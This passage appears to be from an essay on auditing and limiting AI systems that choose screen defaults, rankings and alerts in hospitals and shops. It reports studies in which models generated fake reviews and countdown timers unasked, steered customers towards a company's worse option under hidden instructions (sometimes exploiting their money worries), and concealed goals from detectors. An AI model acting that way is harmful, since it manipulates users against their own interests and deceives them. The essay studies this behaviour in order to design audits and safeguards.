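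Comparing average prescriptions under two presets can greatly overstate the influence of the higher one. In a hypothetical hospital, a model presets 20 tablets for 80 of 100 patients in severe pain and for 20 of 100 patients in mild pain. It presets 10 tablets for everyone else. The higher preset leads doctors to prescribe two more tablets in both groups, 18 instead of 16 for severe pain and 10 instead of 8 for mild pain. But the logged prescriptions average 16.4 tablets under the higher preset and 9.6 under the lower one. The difference is 6.8 tablets instead of two because most patients given the higher preset were in severe pain, while most given the lower preset were in mild pain.

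If the model picked presets at random with those probabilities and the log recorded them, the auditor could correct for this by weighting each prescription by 1 divided by the probability of the preset the doctor saw. A patient in mild pain with a preset of 20 counts as five patients (1 ÷ 0.2), and one in severe pain with the same preset counts as 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). The weighted averages are 14 and 12 tablets, which gives the true difference of two. If the model always preset 20 for severe pain, no calculation could recover the effect for those patients, because none of them would have had the lower preset.

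Randomising layouts in live use avoids most of these problems. The hospitals that rotated opioid presets did this, and Penda did it by running AI Consult in shadow mode for half of its clinicians. Social media platforms have run much larger trials. Researchers working with Meta restored chronological feeds for some users, switched off reshared posts for others, and demoted posts from like-minded sources for a third group. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation.

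Feed ranking can still affect polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five other rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, and found a small reduction in polarisation. A trial shows the influence of only the layouts it compares. When the operator picks those layouts and decides whether to publish, the most profitable design may never be tested.

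### Prompts and contracts

Some steering cannot be seen in either the screen or the user's choices. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The assistant argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. They had instructed it in its prompt to present this ranking as its own judgement.

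The researchers rotated through all six possible rankings, so an auditor comparing many conversations would have found that the assistant favoured no company overall. But anyone reading the prompt would see immediately that the assistant was there to argue for a fixed answer.

Documents can also mislead. Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue ruled out promoting Purdue's products. An auditor should therefore ask for the target the system optimises, its test results and the messages about them, as well as the contract. It also helps to record who can start, veto or override each decision, as *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) recommends for teaching software. But even a prompt that tells a model to favour a sponsor doesn't show how many users were swayed.

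### Why asking users does not settle it

The stock-ranking experiment shows why asking people whether a system influenced them is a poor substitute for measuring its influence, even though asking is much easier. For half of the participants, the assistant tied its arguments to circumstances such as their job, income, household and values. The evidence and the assigned ranking didn't depend on this personalisation.

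The share of participants who changed their ranking after the conversation was 35.0 percent without personalisation and 59.2 percent with it, and the odds of a larger move towards the assistant's ranking about doubled. Yet participants' ratings of the assistant hardly differed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the correctness of its advice at 5.38 without personalisation and 5.42 with it. Six other ratings, including trust, intelligence and willingness to use it again, showed no detectable change. A company that monitored only these ratings would have missed the shift.

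Participants who got personalised arguments reported feeling more influenced than the other group did (5.20 versus 4.46 on a seven-point scale). Someone can see this difference only by comparing the two groups, because a person who answers "5" can't know what they would have decided after the other conversation. People whose first ranking was furthest from the assistant's also tended to move furthest towards it, partly because they had more room to move, even though they tended to rate its advice as less correct.

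The result is limited evidence about decisions. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved towards the assistant's favourite by the same amount with and without personalisation. No money was at stake, and Rahman and colleagues had no group that ranked the companies twice without talking to an assistant. The experiment also varied the framing of an argument, not defaults or list order, which people may notice even less because they contain no argument.

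### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether ticking a box in advance raises the share of patients who get an order from 50 to 55 percent. It wants 80 percent power, meaning that if the rise is real, the trial would detect it four times out of five. It also accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of decisions needed in each arm of the trial is

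(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.55, the required sample is about 1,560 decisions per arm. Halving the effect to 2.5 points roughly quadruples it, to about 6,270.

The formula assumes that all the decisions are independent, but one clinician's decisions resemble each other. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 if each clinician always decides the same way. If every clinician sees only one layout, the hospital has to multiply the sample by

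1 + (decisions per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation.

With 40 decisions per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. Each arm then needs about 4,600 decisions, or 115 clinicians. Collecting more decisions from each clinician helps little. With 400 decisions each, the hospital would still need 82 clinicians per arm, and it would need at least 78 however long it waited. Switching layouts at random between patients avoids most of the increase in sample size, but clinicians may carry habits from one layout to the other.

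Personalisation further increases the number of decisions an audit needs. If the software treats ten kinds of clinician differently, an auditor who wants a separate answer for each kind needs about 4,600 decisions per arm for each. Small experiments often end without a clear answer. In *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 200,000 Amazon search results over 50 days, then ran an experiment that hid or moved the "Amazon's Choice" badge for shoppers. Showing the badge tended to increase clicks and additions to the basket, but the estimates were too uncertain to show how large the effect was.

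### What the system has to record

None of these calculations is possible if the operator kept only the final order or purchase. For each decision, the system should log:

- **Options available:** everything it could have offered, so that an auditor can find what it left out
- **Options shown:** the ones that reached the screen, with their wording, prices and labels
- **Order:** the position of each option, and its original position if another program moved it
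- **Preselected value:** what would have happened if the user had changed nothing
- **Timing:** when the screen or alert appeared, what the user was doing, and how long they took to respond
- **Model version:** the model, prompt and settings in use, since an update can reverse a preference for one row of a page
- **Response:** whether the user accepted, changed or dismissed the suggestion, and whether they reversed the decision later

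If the model chooses between layouts, the log also needs the probability of each one, as the example with the tablets shows.

Outsiders can collect part of this. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items their volunteers saw and 84 million actions such as likes and shares. But their extension received only the top 30 to 50 items each platform sent, so it couldn't log the posts the platform considered but didn't send. Only the operator has the full list of available options. Detailed logs are also a privacy risk, especially in a clinic. The Amazon extension removed card details and delivery addresses before storing anything, and a hospital could similarly give auditors records without names.

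### From influence to harm

A large effect isn't necessarily bad, as Vanderbilt's suicide-risk pop-up shows. After measuring a shift in decisions, an auditor still needs a standard for judging it.

For purchases, a good baseline is what people choose when they are well informed. The auditor could show some customers both phone plans side by side, with nothing preselected and the yearly costs spelled out. If 30 in 100 of them take the €18 plan, compared with 55 in 100 on the shop's own screen, the shop's screen costs every 100 customers about €2,400 a year (25 × €96). The shop may object that the comparison screen's layout also influences choices. Randomizing the order of the plans would answer part of that objection.

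Economists often use buyers' choices to estimate consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. This measure can help show whether a shop harms its customers by ranking its own products higher. Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher in the unpaid results than products with similar visible features. When the team simulated moving the brands down six places, consumer surplus fell by 0.30 percent, because some shoppers prefer those brands and would have more trouble finding them.

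An effect that small is weak evidence that the high ranking helps shoppers, but it suggests that correcting the ranking would bring them little benefit. The model's average price sensitivity comes from outside data, and the model leaves out long-run effects, such as fewer rival products entering the market. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the analysis. A more general problem with using this measure in an audit is that it treats choices as evidence of what people want, while the auditor suspects that the screen altered those choices. The team could separate the effect of rank only because it had experimental data on rank.

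An auditor can ask people whether they regret a choice instead of inferring their preferences from it, but people can't regret missing an option they never knew about. In the Amazon study, 158 people who had received a product rated their satisfaction. Those who had shopped with Amazon's brands hidden were about as satisfied as the others. Some of them might have preferred a hidden product, but the survey didn't include one for them to compare. A better survey would show customers the alternative and then ask whether they want to switch.

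Expert judgement suits medical decisions, where patients often can't tell whether an order was right. The experts shouldn't know which layout the clinician saw, and several should rate each case, because the physicians who reviewed Penda's notes often disagreed. Experts are less useful when the answer depends on personal preferences. All six rankings of the drug companies were defensible, so no panel could have ruled that a participant had moved in the wrong direction.

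Health outcomes matter most in medicine, but measuring them takes the largest trials. By the formula above, detecting a fall in serious harm from 1 percent to 0.8 percent takes about 35,000 patients per arm, even before allowing for similarities between one clinician's patients. A single hospital will usually have to rely instead on expert review and watch for signs of serious harm.

Different measures of a screen's influence can also conflict. Stray and colleagues tested alternative feeds on 9,386 volunteers over six months. The feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But the volunteers also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being didn't change. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. The feeds would look like a modest success to someone who considered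 only polarisation, but a failure to someone who considered only user experience. The team had registered ten outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering one afterwards. An auditor should also register outcomes in advance and say which one will decide the verdict.

### Experimenting on users

The most informative audits change what people see, sometimes without their knowledge. *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on experiments within Reddit, describes how Meta altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to study "emotional contagion", the spread of moods between users. It also describes an unauthorised experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The forum's moderators reported that the experimenters posted AI-generated comments without telling readers or consulting the community.

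Researchers can get consent in many audits. The volunteers in the Amazon and social media studies agreed to install the extensions, and researchers can tell participants that a page may change without saying how. Rahman and colleagues told participants only afterwards that the assistant's ranking had been assigned, and offered to delete their data. Even test accounts can affect people who never consented, because the ones on X liked posts and followed people, although they wrote no posts.

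Asking for consent can also spoil the measurement, as the Vanderbilt team feared when it got permission to skip individual consent. An ethics committee could reasonably waive consent when both layouts are already in ordinary use, nobody knows which is better, and the risk is low. Hiding a warning that experts already believe prevents deaths is harder to justify. In Penda's shadow mode, no clinician saw the red alerts about a patient who later died. A trial that hides such warnings needs someone independent of the operator who reviews them as they arrive and can show them to the clinician or stop the trial.

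## Constraining a model that decides what the screen shows

An audit measures a screen's influence after people have used it. A model that composes screens can make a new one for every user, so auditors will never see most of them. A hospital or shop that runs such a model therefore also needs limits on which screens the model can produce. Any layout has some influence on users, so the limits can't simply forbid influence.

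### Deceptive designs in generated pages

A model asked to build a shop page often adds deceptive designs that nobody requested. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to build either a product overview or a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up for an invented shoe shop. The participants then asked for two rounds of changes to help the business, in neutral words such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive design, and the average was five. The designs included countdown timers and fake customer reviews. ChatGPT gave one disclaimer in the whole study, and only four participants raised concerns about the pages.

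The team also tested two other models. According to heise's *Generated online stores*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted invented testimonials too. Gemini 1.5 Flash used such tricks less often but recommended them, for example pop-ups for visitors about to leave.

All the participants eventually asked for more sales or sign-ups, so a commercial goal may have prompted the tricks. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) varied the goal while having GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 generate 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as baskets, search panels and cancellation forms. With no stated goal, 52.5 percent of the parts contained a deceptive design. With nine business rules, such as "Maximize conversion rate", the share rose to 68.3 percent. With seven usability rules it was 46.7 percent, but the difference from having no stated goal could be due to chance.

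These percentages depend on a broad definition of deception. The designers who labelled the parts counted 226 uses of colour to encourage an action, such as a bright red button, and 114 cases of missing information, many of them sign-up forms without a privacy policy. A real shop might put that policy elsewhere on the page. The overall rate also counts a red button the same as a fake review, which is much worse. The effect of the business rules is better evidence, because the same definition applied to every prompt.

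Chen and colleagues then tested prompts meant to prevent deceptive designs, using two of the models and six kinds of component. The table shows how many of each model's 36 components still contained a deceptive design.

| Added instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 17 |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 17 | 18 |
| Six rules defining deceptive designs | 16 | 17 |
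| Twelve human values, such as privacy and autonomy | 11 | 17 |

The values prompt halved the number for Gemini and made no difference for DeepSeek. Across both models, the differences between the prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.21). These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may respond better. But even the best prompt left deceptive designs in 39 percent of the components, so an instruction alone constrains a model only weakly.

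### Building from an approved catalogue

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a custom interface for almost any request. People overwhelmingly preferred these interfaces to the usual formatted text when they ignored how long the model took. The comparison measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps them choose well.

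Other systems give the model less freedom. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) uses the term "bounded generation" for designs in which the model selects and configures components that people have already vetted. Google's A2UI, an open format for model-generated interfaces, works this way. The application keeps a catalogue of approved components, such as buttons and text fields, and the model sends a description of which ones to use and how to arrange them. The application checks the description and draws the screen. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) gives security as the main reason for this design, since running code that a model has just written is risky.

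A catalogue that keeps out malicious code can still allow a great deal of steering. Google Cloud's *A2UI component gallery reference* lists the settings a model can control:

- **Order:** the model lists the options in a menu and the items in a column in whatever order it likes.
- **Preselection:** a checkbox starts unticked unless the model sets it to ticked, and a group of radio buttons can start with any option selected.
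- **Emphasis:** one button can look raised and another plain, and the model can add badges or give one item more space.
- **Visibility:** an option can sit inside a panel that starts closed.
- **Timing:** a dialog box can open over the page, and one setting stops users from closing it by clicking outside it or pressing Escape.

In one of the reference's examples, a box that asks whether to delete an item has a raised "Delete" button and a plain "Cancel" button. This makes the safer option less prominent, even if nobody intended to steer users.

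The shopping assistant that preselected an €18 phone plan could build its screen entirely from this catalogue. It could select the €18 plan in a group of radio buttons and put the €10 plan in a closed panel called "Other plans", and every component would pass the check.

Designers can close this gap by making the components more specific. A2UI's *Catalogs* describes how each component lists the properties it accepts. The project's example, a flight card, takes a flight number, a fare and some buttons. A shop could define a plan chooser that accepts only the names of the plans that fit the request. The shop's own code would look up the prices, sort the plans and leave them all unselected. The model couldn't preselect the €18 plan because the component would have no setting for it.

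The shop would also have to remove the general components from that screen. The latest version of A2UI lets a model combine several catalogues, so a model with access to ordinary radio buttons could build its own plan chooser instead of using the shop's. A free text box above the chooser would also let the model steer customers, for example by writing "most customers choose the €18 plan" in it.

### What developers tell their models

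AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". An earlier version barred developers from having the model pretend to be neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also says companies using Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

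This wording can apply to screens as well as sentences. A screen that looks like a neutral comparison but puts a sponsor's product first would fall under OpenAI's ban on hidden agendas, and a false countdown would fall under Anthropic's ban on exploiting weaknesses. The €18 plan is harder to classify, because its price is visible and preselected options are common in shops. Under a general rule, the model has to make that judgement each time it builds a screen.

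Models also differ greatly in how much they resist a company's hidden goals. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models everyday choices between two options, such as a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They recorded which option each model recommended, then gave it instructions, hidden from the customer, to get the customer to take the other one. The nine open models steered customers towards the company's option in 54 percent of replies, up from 14 percent without the instructions. Google's Gemini models did so in 87 to 91 percent of replies.

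Newer OpenAI models pushed the company's option less often, from 67 percent of replies for GPT-4.1 Mini to 31 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini and about 2 percent at most for GPT-6.1 Sol. The test shows that a model can follow a company's other instructions without pushing a bad option, but not whether the Model Spec caused the change. It covered only written advice. A model that doesn't recommend the voucher might still list it first, and nobody seems to have tested the newest models on that.

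A company can also word its instructions to sound legitimate. When the instructions presented the goal as approved by management and the legal team, the open models pushed it in 63 percent of replies. In one reply, a model talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery and cited the policy as a reason.

### What the model should maximise

One can write the task of a model that composes screens as an optimisation problem. Let x be what the system knows about the request, ℓ a layout, c the option the user ends up choosing and U(c, x) the benefit of that option to the user. Let A(ℓ) be the time and attention the layout costs. The model should choose the layout that maximises

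sum over all options c of [P(c given ℓ and x) × U(c, x)] − A(ℓ),

using only layouts from a permitted set, L(x). The limits discussed below define that set.

If the system knew U, limits could never raise this maximum. A patient would lose something if the best layout were outside L(x), and otherwise the limits would make no difference. In practice the system has only an estimate of U, and when that estimate is wrong, a layout with a strong influence moves people towards the wrong option as effectively as it would move them towards the right one. The limits give up some benefit when the model is right in exchange for less harm when it is wrong, or when its operator has quietly replaced U with something else.

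Operators often use clicks or acceptance in place of U because they are easy to record. Take the doctor whose software drafted every atorvastatin order for 40 milligrams. Let m be the share of drafts that match what the doctor would have chosen anyway, and k the share of the other drafts that the doctor leaves unchanged. Then

acceptance rate = m + (1 − m) × k.

In that example m was 0.6 and k was 0.5, so doctors accepted 80 percent of drafts. A better model that raised m to 0.65 would raise acceptance to 82.5 percent. If the designers instead made the dose slightly harder to change, so that doctors left three quarters of the mismatched drafts alone, acceptance would rise to 90 percent. But the drafts would be no better, and 30 patients in 100 would get a dose the doctor wouldn't have chosen, up from 20.

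The formula also shows that the harder a draft is to change, the less a system trained on acceptance gains from getting it right. An extra percentage point of m adds 1 − k points to the acceptance rate, which is half a point when k is 0.5 and a quarter of a point when k is 0.75.

Asking users for their approval isn't enough to constrain the model. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which models trained on people's feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

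A better training signal would come from leaving the field blank in a random sample of cases and recording what the doctor enters. This measures m directly, and making the draft harder to change can't improve the result. Doctors would have to type a little more in those cases. The method also treats the doctor's own choice as correct, so a hospital would still need experts to review some of the orders.

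### Who sets the default

The simplest way to limit a model's control over defaults is to have people set them instead. People with no stake in the result write a policy, such as "10 tablets after a hernia repair", and the software fills in that value or leaves the field blank. The policy has an owner and a review date. When the old preset of 20 tablets in Memphis turned out to be too high, one change corrected it for every patient. A single change could not have done this if a model had chosen a different number for each doctor.

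Using a fixed preset means accepting that it will suit some patients badly, even though a model that uses the patient's record could often choose a better number. For example, the preset of 12 doses after tonsillectomies was too low for at least a quarter of patients.

A reviewed policy can have conditions, however. After the trial by Bongiovanni and colleagues, the hospital unticked its painkiller box for patients with a recorded contraindication, and applied this rule to everyone. A model could search past cases for more conditions of this kind for the committee to consider. It could also show the doctor advice that the doctor can check, such as "This patient needed 18 tablets after a similar operation last year."

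This process is slow, and it isn't worth the trouble for trivial defaults, such as whether an app remembers a delivery address.

### When to leave the field blank

Some decisions should have no default, even one set by policy. According to *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, requiring an active choice can ease both main objections to defaults: that they make some people worse off and that they weaken people's control over their decisions. The review also describes defaults whose effects lasted after the original form was restored, so a bad default can leave people with a habit.

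The drawback of active choice is the effort it takes. A doctor who has to fill in 12 blank fields for every patient will start typing the same 12 values from habit, and shoppers who face a question on every page will click anything to get past it. People also make mistakes when no preset influences them. A blank field is better only if it leads to fewer or less serious errors than the preset would.

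A short calculation can help to decide. Suppose a preset is right for a share q of patients, and doctors keep it for a share k of the others. With a blank field, doctors enter a wrong value for a share e of patients and spend effort t on each entry. If a wrong value does harm H, measured in the same units as the effort, the blank field is better when

(1 − q) × k > e + t ÷ H.

If the preset is right for 90 percent of patients and doctors keep half of the wrong values, 5 patients in 100 get a wrong value. If it is right for only 60 percent, 20 in 100 do. In medicine H is usually so much larger than t that the last term hardly matters, and the better option is the one that produces fewer errors. Doctors working from a blank field may well make fewer than 20 errors per 100 patients, but they may not make fewer than 5. For a choice of font, t matters more than H and a preset is nearly always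 better.

So active choice belongs where errors are serious and people's needs or preferences differ widely. But the formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If too many tablets is more dangerous than too few, a low preset can still be better than a blank field.

### Ranking without the sponsor

A ranked list should follow a criterion stated on the screen, such as "cheapest first, including fees, among plans with at least 20 gigabytes". The first plan still benefits from its position, but users know why it is first and can check the ranking with simple arithmetic.

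Sellers can exploit a simple ranking criterion. If the list counts only the monthly price, they will move costs into a joining fee. Some good rankings are also hard to describe briefly. A person who asks for "a quiet hotel my parents would like" wants a judgement that sorting by a number can't provide. In such cases the model can decide which hotels qualify and explain why each one does, and the application can then sort them by price or distance, or shuffle them. The order no longer shows which hotel the model thinks fits best, but the model can still give that opinion in words, where the user can disagree with it.

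Payment should not affect the ranking. One test is to swap the sponsors' names, keep everything else the same, and check that the list does not change. The easiest way to pass is to give the ranking model no information about who pays. In the flight study by Wu and colleagues, the models steered users because their prompts named the sponsors. But a model trained on revenue could learn which airlines pay without being given a list, so revenue has to stay out of both the prompt and the training target. The test also has to cover which options are included, since Purdue influenced which treatments were on the pain alert's menu, not their order.

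Advertising pays for free assistants, and a company that can't sell influence over the answers will earn less. Some users who can't afford a subscription might then get a worse model or none. The company can still sell a separate, labelled space beside the answer, as long as the model giving the answer doesn't write or choose what goes there, but advertisers would pay less for a space that users can ignore. However, part of the lost income would have come from users who bought a $1,300 flight when an equivalent one cost $600, so they would have been funding the free assistant through higher fares.

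Companies may also favour their own products without a sponsor. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. A dishonest business might not register its goal, and this is difficult to detect from conversations alone. When Jiang's team told models to hide the goal, detectors trained only on openly stated goals did little better than guessing whether there was one. Detectors trained on several ways of hiding it did considerably better. Registration would still be useful, because investigators who found an undeclared goal in a company's prompt wouldn't have to prove that it had changed anyone's decision.

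### A budget for interruptions

Because pop-ups from different departments take up the same clinicians' attention, a hospital can cap the total number and make departments compete for places. Suppose the hospital allows an average of five pop-ups per clinician per day. It could run all the proposed alerts for a month without displaying them, have the model estimate the benefit of each one, and find the threshold that an average of five per clinician per day would exceed. After that, an alert from any department would interrupt only if its estimated benefit was above the threshold. The rest would go to a side panel.

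A strict daily limit would work badly because a clinician who reached it by noon would get no warnings in the afternoon. With a threshold, the number of warnings can vary from day to day while the average stays at five.

Even so, a warning that would have saved a patient as a pop-up will sometimes end up in the side panel, where clinicians may ignore it, as they mostly did at Vanderbilt. This is the most serious drawback of any limit in this section, and people will be able to name the patient. Patients harmed because a clinician dismissed the fortieth pop-up of the day unread count just as much, though they are harder to identify.

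Two measures can reduce the risk. The hospital can keep a short list of dangers that always trigger an interruption, such as a drug to which the patient has had a severe allergic reaction. These interruptions should count towards the average, or every department will try to get its alerts onto the list. A pharmacist or nurse can also review the warnings that miss the threshold and so don't interrupt the doctor.

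The estimates of benefit also need checking, because the model won't interrupt anyone about a danger it misses. The hospital should have clinicians rate a random sample of cases from above and below the threshold, and should correct the estimates where they are wrong.

### Needs and weaknesses

A model that knows a lot about a user can fit the screen to what the person needs or to what makes them easy to steer. Jiang and colleagues tested the difference with pairs of messages that differed in one sentence. In one message the customer wrote, "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and in the other that money was not an issue. With the hidden goal, the open models pushed the company's option 10.4 percentage points more often when the customer said money was tight (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 12.4). Anxiety had a similar effect of 6.7 points. For the newest Gemini model, the effects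 were about 20 points.

In the airline voucher example, the model recommended the $420 refund in all 20 attempts when it had no goal. When it was given one, it told a customer who was short of money to take the $150 voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

A difficulty that the customer discloses may move the screen towards what the model would recommend with no commercial goal, but never towards the operator's option. Banning the use of such facts entirely would also stop the model from helping. A customer who is short of money has good reason to want the cheapest plan at the top, and GPT-5.4 Mini used the same remark about money in the customer's favour when it advised against paying for a seat reservation that the airline had told it to sell. Testers can use pairs of messages like Jiang's on layouts as well as on words, by checking whether the preselected plan or the order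 changes when the customer mentions being anxious.

Some information has little use except for steering decisions. A system might record how fast a doctor clicks, how late in the shift it is, or how often the doctor accepts presets. These signals can show when a doctor is rushed and most likely to accept a default, and the part of the system that sets the layout does not need them. A tired doctor might benefit from a simpler screen, but the system can provide a button for it so that the doctor, who knows how tired they are, makes the choice.

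### Labels and the way back

A label can tell the user where a default came from, for example "surgery committee default, reviewed March 2026". Studies have found that defaults still work when people are told about them, though designers sometimes worry that they won't. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. They told people about the default either before they filled in the form or afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still had an effect. In the review of 61 default studies, disclosed defaults worked about as well as undisclosed ones.

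A hospital with a well-chosen preset can therefore label it honestly without losing much of its influence, but a label also gives little protection against a bad preset. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design still reported being influenced by it. Labels are still worth having because a doctor who doubts the 10 can find out who chose it and complain, and an inspector can compare the number on the screen with the committee's policy. For this reason, the label on a default should name its source instead of just reading "recommended".

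Easy reversal gives more protection, because it helps people who notice the problem late. In *Self++*, a proposal for AI in augmented reality, Piumsomboon (2026) argues that people must always be able to contest and override what a system does. A designer can easily weaken that right. In one of Piumsomboon's examples, a calendar highlights the weeks when a person should rest and asks for confirmation before they can skip a rest day. The person can still skip it, but doing so takes an extra step.

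A stricter rule would require that declining or changing an option take no more steps than accepting it. This would exclude a pattern Chen and colleagues found 31 times in generated pages, where people could go forward but not back. Some baskets had no way to remove an item, and some sign-in boxes had no close button. The rule needs exceptions where one choice is much more dangerous. For example, an extra click before ordering ten times the usual dose is sensible. A committee can approve these exceptions the same way it approves defaults.

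Some decisions can't be undone once the patient has taken the tablet or the flight has left. Except in an emergency, the software can hold these orders for a few minutes to give the user time to cancel. A doctor who never notices the mistake won't cancel the order, so the delay can't replace the limits on what the screen preselects.

### One medication order

Suppose a woman is going home after a hernia repair. She takes a sedative, and a scanned letter in her record mentions kidney disease that nobody has entered as a diagnosis. The surgeon says, "Let's give her something for the pain," and a model that listens to the visit and reads the record prepares the order screen. The limits divide the work as follows.

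| Part of the screen | What the model may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient facts | Find the kidney disease and link to the letter | Present a fact without its source |
| List of drugs | Mark a drug as risky for this patient and say why | Add or remove drugs |
| Order of the list | Nothing; the software follows the hospital's pain guideline | Move a drug up or down |
| Selected drug | Select a drug the surgeon has named | Select one the surgeon hasn't named |
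| Number of tablets | Suggest another number in words, with a reason | Change the committee's preset |
| Warnings | Estimate the benefit of a pop-up | Hide a warning that must always interrupt |
| The surgeon's habits | Nothing | Use the surgeon's speed or past acceptances to set the layout |

The surgeon named no drug, so nothing is selected. Paracetamol is first on the list and ibuprofen second, with the note "Kidney disease, see letter of 4 March" beside it. The surgeon decides that paracetamol won't be enough and selects an opioid. The quantity field fills with 10, labelled as the committee's default for this operation. A pop-up appears because opioids and sedatives together can stop a person's breathing, and the pharmacy has put that combination on the list of dangers that always trigger an interruption. The surgeon lowers the quantity to six and asks the patient not to take the sedative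 on the same evening.

The hospital can enforce most of the table through the catalogue. Its order component would accept a patient, a set of notes with links to their sources, and a drug name, but it would reject any drug name that isn't in the transcript. It would have no settings for the order of the list or the number of tablets, so a model couldn't change them even if it were prompted to or a sponsor had paid for the change.

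The model still influences the surgeon through the facts it finds. If it misses the letter, ibuprofen appears with no note, and a surgeon who is used to seeing notes may take its absence as a sign that the drug is safe. The screen should list the documents the model has read. If the model reads a letter filed in the wrong record, it warns against ibuprofen for no reason, and the patient may get an opioid she didn't need. The link lets the surgeon discover the mistake, but only if the surgeon opens it.

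The hospital also has to do a lot of work before the first patient arrives. Someone must choose and review a default number of tablets for each common operation, and decide which dangers must always trigger an interrupting alert. A large hospital has committees for this, but a small clinic would probably have to adopt a professional society's defaults or leave the quantity blank.
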